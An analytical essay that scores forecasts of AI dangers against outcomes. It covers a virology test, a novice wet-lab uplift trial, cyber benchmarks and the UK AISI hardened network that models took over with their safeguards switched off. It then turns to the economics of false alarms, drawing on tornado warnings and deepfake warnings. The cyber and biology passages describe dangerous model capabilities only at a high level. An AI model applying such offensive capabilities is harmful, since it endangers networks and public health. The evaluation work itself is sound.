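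### Two surprises in biology

Forecasts about biology included both overestimates and underestimates in the same year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, and 57 virologists helped write it, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

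Most respondents thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Their forecasts were off by more than five years, which is a very large error for a question about an existing test.

Some of that error may reflect which results were available to report. The survey covered 13 possible capabilities, and the institute found that AI had reached this one and probably one other. Forecasts for the remaining 11 may still prove too early, too late or about right, so the first result doesn't show that experts' forecasts were five years too late for all 13.

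A laboratory study by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, produced the opposite surprise. Active Site recruited 153 novices, gave them materials and minimal instructions, and set them tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless kind of virus often used in research. Over eight weeks, one randomly chosen group could use only the internet, while the other could also use several leading language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

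Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares their predictions with the outcome.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
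| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the models made no detectable difference. Five of 76 people succeeded in one group and four of 77 in the other, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit. The true success rate with language models could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling from 6% to 12%, but it does rule out the 27% that the median forecaster expected.

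Forecasters in 2025 badly underestimated how well AI would answer questions about laboratory problems and badly overestimated how much it would help a beginner carry out experiments. Both predictions were about capability, but the virology test gave the model all the relevant facts and a set of possible answers. It did not measure whether a novice whose cells were dying could notice the problem, describe it to the model and follow the advice.

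The virologists gave the highest forecasts for both groups, including the one without AI, so they seem to have underrated how hard their own work is for beginners. This may explain their poor result. But there were only 17 virologists, so the gap between them and the other forecasters could be due to chance.

After seeing the results, forecasters expected that 7% of novices with language models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Those forecasts are unresolved. The forecasters now expect slow progress, but earlier forecasts of slow progress on tests in the same field were wrong. Repeating the trial with current models would be a good check on whether forecasters have corrected too far.

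### Surprises in hacking

Models also did better than expected on hacking tests after Cybench. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The trend was a straight line fitted to the scores of models since early 2025 on an index that combined about 15 hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI fitted the line after both models existed, so it was not a forecast made in advance. But someone who had expected past progress to continue would have expected this level of skill later than it arrived.

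The people who called Mythos overhyped had some evidence. Several early comparisons used an unfinished version, which was close to GPT-5.5 in skill. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, which would hide even a large difference in skill. Their mistake shows that people can underestimate a model when a test has become too easy.

They had a stronger case about finding software flaws than about exploiting them. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in free use of its models, so greater effort may explain much of the rise. Mythos found one minor flaw in the heavily checked code of curl, a tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Whether a warning about Mythos was too strong therefore depends on whether it concerned finding flaws or exploiting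 them.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it had underestimated how soon AI models would solve its hardest cyber test. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), in April Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended practice network. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network with no deliberate weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, as quoted in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

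That is an underestimate by professional AI testers, but its size is unclear because nobody had published a date. The network was also easier than its designers intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that an error in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. De Zoete's expectation was presumably about the network as designed. The error can't have made the task easy, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. A new test with the router fixed would show how much of the surprise was due to the models.

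Zorz lists other limits on the result. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security staff responding to attacks, and unlike most real companies' networks, it was small and had no cloud services.

Another reason forecasters misjudge hacking tests may be that what people find difficult is an imperfect guide to what is difficult for models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular had labelled easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, though by a small margin. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", so a forecast that they would solve everything would have been an overestimate.

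Halstead and Righetti's survey on hacking may prove to be an underestimate, as with Cybench, since they already consider its median dates of 2029 and 2031 conservative. The forecast that text worms like Morris II would be in the wild by March 2027 may prove to be an overestimate. Both are still unresolved.

### Fourteen predictions with known outcomes

The table below covers surveys in which people gave a number or a date before the outcome was known. It includes predictions about what AI could do, or how dangerous a developer would rate its models, if the published results give both the forecast and the outcome. It leaves out forecasts of company revenue and public opinion, trend lines fitted afterwards, and remarks without a number, such as de Zoete's. The dates show when the forecasts were made.

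A score forecast counts as close if it was within 5% of the outcome. For an event that happened, a probability below 50% counts as an underestimate, and a higher one counts as correctly rating the event more likely than not. The tournament figures are the superforecasters' probabilities for the results that models achieved. The experts' probabilities were higher but also below 50% in every case. The rows marked Epoch AI come from AI Digest's survey.

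| Source | Date | Claim | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | 9.3% chance of the MATH score achieved | Happened | Underestimate |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | 7.2% chance of the MMLU score achieved | Happened | Underestimate |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | 20.1% chance of the QuALITY score achieved | Happened | Underestimate |
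| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | 2.3% chance of the Olympiad gold result | Happened in July 2025 | Underestimate |
| Epoch AI | Winter 2024–25 | RE-Bench score of 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| Epoch AI | Winter 2024–25 | SWE-bench Verified score of 88% | 80.9% | Overestimate |
| Epoch AI | Winter 2024–25 | Cybench score of 62% | 82% | Underestimate |
| Epoch AI | Winter 2024–25 | OSWorld score of 60% | 72.6% | Underestimate |
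| Epoch AI | Winter 2024–25 | FrontierMath score of 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| Epoch AI | Winter 2024–25 | 60% chance that OpenAI raises its cybersecurity rating | Raised | Right side of even |
| Epoch AI | Winter 2024–25 | 30% chance that OpenAI raises its rating for biological and similar weapons | Raised | Underestimate |
| Epoch AI | Winter 2024–25 | 65% chance that OpenAI raises its autonomy rating | Raised | Right side of even |
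| Forecasting Research Institute | Before April 2025 | AI matches the top virology team after 2030 | Matched by April 2025 | Underestimate |
| Parry and colleagues | 2025 | 27% of novices with language models complete the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | Overestimate |

Eight of the 14 predictions are underestimates, two are overestimates and four are neither. This is not a random sample of predictions about AI danger, because organisations that take AI risk seriously chose most of the questions, and they could ask only about things that someone planned to measure.

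The 14 rows are also far from independent, because they come from only four surveys and one burst of progress in language models could have produced most of the underestimates. Of the four surveys, two leaned clearly towards underestimates, AI Digest's leaned slightly that way, and the laboratory survey leaned towards overestimates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes AI Digest's respondents as about right on benchmarks overall, which is fair if one averages their errors.

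Two of the underestimates, the Olympiad and the virology test, come from questions about when something would happen, which are biased towards counting early arrivals. Without them, the table has six underestimates and two overestimates. The bias therefore does not fully explain the lean towards underestimates, but the lean is too weak to support a rule such as "expect AI dangers sooner than forecasters do".

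### Where each kind of error gathers

A common explanation for why warnings did not come true despite rapid progress is that people underestimate AI's performance on tests and overestimate its effect on society. Epoch AI quotes a version of this from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models become impressive at the pace optimists about AI progress predict but useful at the slower pace sceptics predict.

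The first half fits the table fairly well. Ten of the 14 rows are about tests, and forecasters underestimated seven of them, overestimated one and came close on two. The seven include both tests of a plainly dangerous skill, Cybench and the virology test. The one they overestimated, SWE-bench Verified, was the benchmark respondents most expected companies to focus on.

Overestimates are much harder to count than underestimates. Warnings about the 2024 elections overestimated the harm, and anyone who expected Auto-GPT to spread in 2023 overestimated it, but hardly any of these warnings included a number. The 2018 bet on a viral political deepfake did include one, and the people who expected the deepfake lost. We can't calculate an error rate from a handful of predictions that people remember because they failed.

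Forecasts in AI Digest's survey about AI's wider effects on society erred in both directions. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and the figure was about 0.6%. But they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but extending recent growth from the correct figure would still have produced a forecast well below the actual revenue. Revenue is a reasonable proxy for how much people use AI, so this underestimate is a counterexample to the idea that forecasters always overrate AI's effects outside the laboratory.

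The laboratory trial is a different kind of counterexample. It measured a capability and no one was harmed, yet forecasters expected five times as much success as the novices achieved. The results best fit a division between what a model can do alone, with a clear task and a quick way to check the answer, and what people manage to do with its help in a messy setting. One trial is weak evidence for this division, and the hacking results are a reason not to rely on it too much, because a computer network is a setting where a model can act without a person's physical help.

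Superforecasters expected less from AI than experts did, both on benchmarks and in the laboratory trial. This made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on the benchmarks, where models did better than people expected, but seems to have made them more accurate on the trial, where models did worse. Their success on the trial is therefore only weak evidence of better judgement about biology.

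Short-term accuracy also did not show whose larger fears deserve more trust. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' scores and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers at everything by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were about equally accurate. The people who most accurately predicted the laboratory trial gave a 0.18% chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for everyone who predicted the trial. That difference is small given how widely individual answers varied.

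The tournament did include questions about harm, such as those on bioweapons and nuclear weapons. Individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. This is weak evidence that people overestimate danger, because a rule that gives every disaster a 0% chance does badly only when a disaster happens, and so will outscore a perfect forecaster over most short periods. If 20 independent disasters each have a 2% chance, there is a 67% chance that none happens, and the rule then scores better than someone who correctly said 2% each time.

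A few years without an epidemic caused by people reveal little about whether forecasts of one were too high, because the forecast risks were so low. In the first biology survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. AI had already matched that team when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group, but the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question covered a slightly wider range of disasters. Either the second group thought the capability was less dangerous, or the first group had overestimated how much it would worry them.

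If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, that will not show which figure was better. The chance of a year without one is 99.7% if the lower figure is right and 98.5% if the higher one is. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would need about 190 such years in a row to consider the lower figure ten times as likely as the higher one.

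## What false alarms and missed dangers each cost

Even if people overestimated AI dangers as often as they underestimated them, the two mistakes might not be equally serious. An unnecessary software repair may take a company an afternoon, while failing to make a necessary one can shut the company down for weeks. How many false alarms people should tolerate depends on how much harm each mistake does and on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings.

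### When a precaution is worth its cost

Weather forecasters and economists use a standard rule for this. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *L* the loss if it happens, and *r* the share of that loss that a precaution would avoid. On average, the precaution saves *p* × *L* × *r*. If it costs *C*, it is worth taking when

*p* > *C* / (*L* × *r*).

For example, a $10 million programme of emergency repairs might halve the damage from a worm like NotPetya, which did about $10 billion of damage. The programme breaks even if the probability of such a worm is $10 million / ($10 billion × 0.5), or 0.2%. At that probability, 499 of every 500 alarms would be false. The 500 programmes would cost $5 billion, and the one that was needed would save $5 billion. An official who ran 50 of them would have a 90% chance of never seeing a worm, and would probably look foolish despite having made a reasonable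 decision each time.

If repeated false alarms made companies so weary that the programme prevented only a tenth of the damage, the threshold would rise to 1%, or 99 false alarms for each true one.

This version of the rule assumes that the $10 million is spent whether or not anyone responds. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) considered warnings that cost money only when people act on them. In their version of Aesop's fable, six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each. The boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above $60 / $600, or 10%. If half the villagers always stay at home, the cost and the benefit of his cry both halve, so the threshold is still 10%.

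The best threshold for warning rises only if frequent warnings make the villagers less likely to respond. In one of Roulston and Smith's examples, responding costs 1% of the possible loss, so the simple rule is to warn at any probability above 1%. But only about 40% of people respond to a forecaster who warns that readily, compared with 79% if the forecaster waits for a probability of 30%. If high and low probabilities are about equally common, waiting for 30% cuts the average cost by more than half. The best threshold therefore depends heavily on how quickly people stop responding.

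### Do people stop responding?

About three-quarters of the tornado warnings issued in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared areas with different shares of false alarms between 1986 and 2004. Areas where the share was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas) had 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, other things being equal. More advance notice prevented about as many deaths as false alarms caused, so they concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

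In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed residents within a month of a tornado warning about what they did when they heard it, which casualty figures don't show. People in counties with higher false alarm rates were less likely to have acted. The estimate implies that raising the false alarm rate by ten percentage points lowers the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%.

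Yet the same people were largely unaware of the false alarms. Nearly 65% rated their frequency at one or two out of ten, although most warnings in most areas were false. People might learn from experience without being able to say how often warnings are false, or counties with many false alarms might differ in some other way that affects how people respond. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result.

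A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), did not find the effect. It used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, and the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. However, about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false. Some of those counties may have had only a few warnings, which would make the share a poor measure of what residents had experienced and could hide a real effect.

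Experiments avoid the problem of differences between counties. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, participants followed the advice less when 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were. The effect was moderate, and reducing false alarms below the usual level did not significantly improve compliance, so the experiment doesn't support cutting them as far as possible.

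*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) tested both kinds of error on 2,000 people in Britain. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants saw a forecast and said how many of their 500 points they would spend on protection against extreme weather. One group had mostly accurate forecasts, another many false alarms, and a third many missed alarms. In the last season all three groups had accurate forecasts, so any difference came from their earlier experience.

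| Earlier forecasts | Average payment after a warning | Average payment without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Many false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Many missed alarms | 349 points | 202 points |

False alarms made up about 28% of the warnings in the first group and 57% in the second. Doubling their share reduced spending after a warning by only about 8%. If the benefit of the repair programme fell in the same proportion, *r* would drop from 0.5 to 0.46 and the threshold would rise from 0.2% to about 0.22%. For *r* to fall to 0.1, people would have to react much more strongly than they did in this experiment.

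False alarms had a small but lasting effect on spending. Those in the first three seasons reduced spending at the end about as much as recent ones did. Missed alarms were also costly, because people who had experienced them spent more on protection even when the forecast was reassuring. This effect was less persistent, as recent missed alarms raised spending more than early ones did.

False alarms sometimes have a larger effect. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that an evacuation alarm in the American town of Carnation repeatedly went off by mistake. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that "nobody's coming up". A single mistake seems to matter less. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a University College London briefing, Mackie (2023) advises that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond as readily to the next warning.

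All this evidence is about familiar dangers that either occur or don't within hours or months. Warnings about AI often concern something that has never happened, and many are for legislators, who may react differently from householders. The studies make it plausible that false alarms about AI reduce trust, but they can't show by how much.

### Warnings that make people doubt real videos

False alarms about deepfakes could do a different kind of damage, because voters who have heard that any video might be fake may stop believing real ones. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested this in two online experiments in 2020, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*.

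In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. A random half of each group also saw a warning above the video that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said. The warning made people more suspicious of both videos but no better at telling them apart. On a seven-point scale, it raised belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points among people watching the deepfake and 0.73 among people watching the real recording.

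The second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which the Republican politician Mitt Romney promised to protect abortion rights. Among 1,925 people, the same warning raised the share who thought the clip was fake from 24% to 35%. The share who said that Romney had ever supported access to abortion also fell by 14 percentage points, so the warning left some viewers knowing less about his record.

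Whether the warning does more good than harm depends on what share of the videos voters see are fake. In the first experiment, the warning led about 11 more people in every hundred to identify the deepfake as fake. In the second, it led about 10 more in every hundred to reject a real clip. If voters saw 99 real political videos for each deepfake, a warning with these effects would cause about 90 mistaken doubts for each correct one. Believing a fake would then have to be about 90 times as harmful as doubting a real video for the warning's benefit to equal its harm.

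That figure probably overstates the damage from ordinary news coverage. Ternovski and colleagues placed the warning directly above the video and did not measure how quickly the warning's effect faded. The clip would also have surprised viewers who knew Romney's party, which gave them more reason to suspect it.

Better warnings may avoid the problem. Another researcher reports in The Conway Daily Sun, an American newspaper, that in their own study, written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. Ternovski and colleagues tested only a general warning, and they accept that training people to recognise fakes might work better.

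Even a warning that helps viewers recognise a fake may prevent only part of the harm. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake. In the cost rule, *r* is low for such a warning, so the threat has to be more likely before the warning is worth giving.

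### Politicians who call real scandals fake

Once voters know about deepfakes, a politician caught on camera can claim that the recording is a deepfake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of such a lie the "liar's dividend". Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, report evidence that politicians can benefit this way. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story fake.

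The lie worked against written reports. In the first experiment, it cut the share of people who opposed the politician from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Against video, it had no detectable benefit for the politician in three of four tests. The exception was a test just after the 2022 elections, in which the politician also blamed political opponents for the supposed fake.

It is less clear that warnings about deepfakes created this dividend. In a separate test, calling the story misinformation gained slightly more support than a plain denial, but the difference could have been chance, and politicians were denying scandals long before deepfakes existed. The lie also worked best on text, which anyone could already invent without AI. But the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between early 2021 and late 2022, and the one successful lie about a video came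 at the end of that period. Researchers could test whether warnings matter by showing one to a random half of participants before the politician's denial and comparing how well the denial works in each group.

There is a partial remedy. In one of the experiments, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim removed most of the gain.

Unfounded suspicion can also hurt people who are not politicians. Ternovski and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania woman whom police accused of making a deepfake of teenage cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts found no sign that anyone had altered the video, and the officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye".

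Even an accurate warning that deepfakes are common would make people doubt real videos and give liars an excuse. But it would also protect people against actual deepfakes, whereas an exaggerated warning does the same harm with less benefit.

### Attention taken from other harms

Simon and colleagues worry that alarm about elections drew attention away from sexual deepfakes, and the same concern applies to fraud. While commentators discussed what might happen to democracy, criminals were already cloning voices to steal money, and people were making sexual images of women and girls without their consent. If lawmakers and journalists have limited time, a false alarm about elections leaves them less time to address these harms.

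In March 2021, Ternovski and colleagues found 11,700 articles mentioning deepfakes on five popular American news sites, and 62.5% of them used words such as "threat" or "danger". They also cite an analysis of news coverage that found extreme hypothetical examples, such as a fake Vladimir Putin declaring war on Britain. But their count did not separate articles about politics from articles about pornography, so it can't show that coverage of one displaced coverage of the other.

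Concern about one use of a technology can help with others. The robocall ban that followed the fake Biden call, for example, covers fraudsters as well as political consultants. In 2025 Congress also made it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent, but that was more than seven years after they began to spread online. The delay gives some support to the charge that election warnings drew attention away from other harms, although legislatures are often slow for other reasons. A better test would be to compare how much time legislatures spent on each problem before and after major election warnings.

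### The charge of crying wolf

Critics can argue more broadly that AI safety researchers have warned of serious dangers since at least the release of GPT-2, that the disasters have not come, and that the public should therefore stop listening to them.

*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* illustrates the usual reply to complaints about false alarms. A boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers find no wolf and call him an alarmist, although he never said there was one. He protests that a false alarm does much less harm than a missed wolf. By Roulston and Smith's rule, he would be right to call out if responding did less than 5% of the harm a wolf would be likely to do.

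The reply has limits. If the boy's 5% is accurate and each occasion is independent, there is a 36% chance that 20 warnings pass without a wolf, so the villagers have little reason to complain. For 60 warnings the chance is under 5%, and by then they should suspect that his figure is too high. The reply also doesn't cover the many well-known warnings about AI that came without a probability.

A second difficulty is that people may stop heeding warnings even if the estimates behind them are perfect. Stating the probability seems to help. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2018), Bolton and Katok had students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost or risk a larger loss. Some students saw the probability of the loss, while others saw only a recommendation. False alarms did more damage to trust in the recommendations, which had sounded certain. But students who saw recommendations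 stuck more consistently to the choice that was usually right, and giving both the probability and a recommendation captured most of the benefits of each.

Many different people warn about many different AI dangers. Much of the alarm about the 2024 elections came from journalists, officials and campaigners, not from the people who test models for dangerous abilities. If the public treats them all as one group, careful researchers lose credibility when others exaggerate. The person who exaggerates gets all of the attention but shares the loss of credibility with everyone else, so there will probably be more false alarms than the cost rule would justify.

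### Where the rule breaks down

The simple rule includes only the direct cost of a precaution, but some precautions create dangers of their own. For instance, restricting a model that is good at hacking might keep it from criminals but also from people who would have used it to repair software. If a $10 million restriction raised the chance of another attack, one that would cause $10 billion in damage, by 0.1 percentage points, it would add $10 million in expected losses, and the threshold in the first example would double to 0.4%. If it raised that chance by a full percentage point, the threshold would be 2.2%. A precaution that increases the harm it is meant to prevent is not worth taking at any probability.

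The rule also needs a reasonably good estimate of *p*. If one forecaster puts the chance of the worm at 0.05% and another at 0.5%, the first should reject the repair programme and the second should accept it. Tenfold differences are common in forecasts about AI.

Very large losses make this much worse. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, a $10 million precaution that halved the loss would be worth taking at any probability above one in five million. Nobody can tell a one-in-five-million chance from a one-in-five-billion chance, so anyone who can describe a bad enough disaster can demand the money, and by describing a worse one they can demand any amount. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging.

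One response is to ignore every danger with a probability below some cut-off, such as one in 10,000. But this policy would ignore a thousand independent dangers that each have a one in 100,000 chance of happening, even though the chance that at least one of them happens is about 1%.

It seems better to ask what evidence supports the probability, and to consider unlikely harms from the precaution as well. If a one-in-five-million chance that an AI system destroys a year of output counts in favour of a restriction, a similar chance that the restriction leads to an equally large loss must count against it. When neither figure is based on evidence, the calculation gives no reason for or against acting. The worm example is different because NotPetya provides a real figure for the loss, and researchers can test how well the repairs work.
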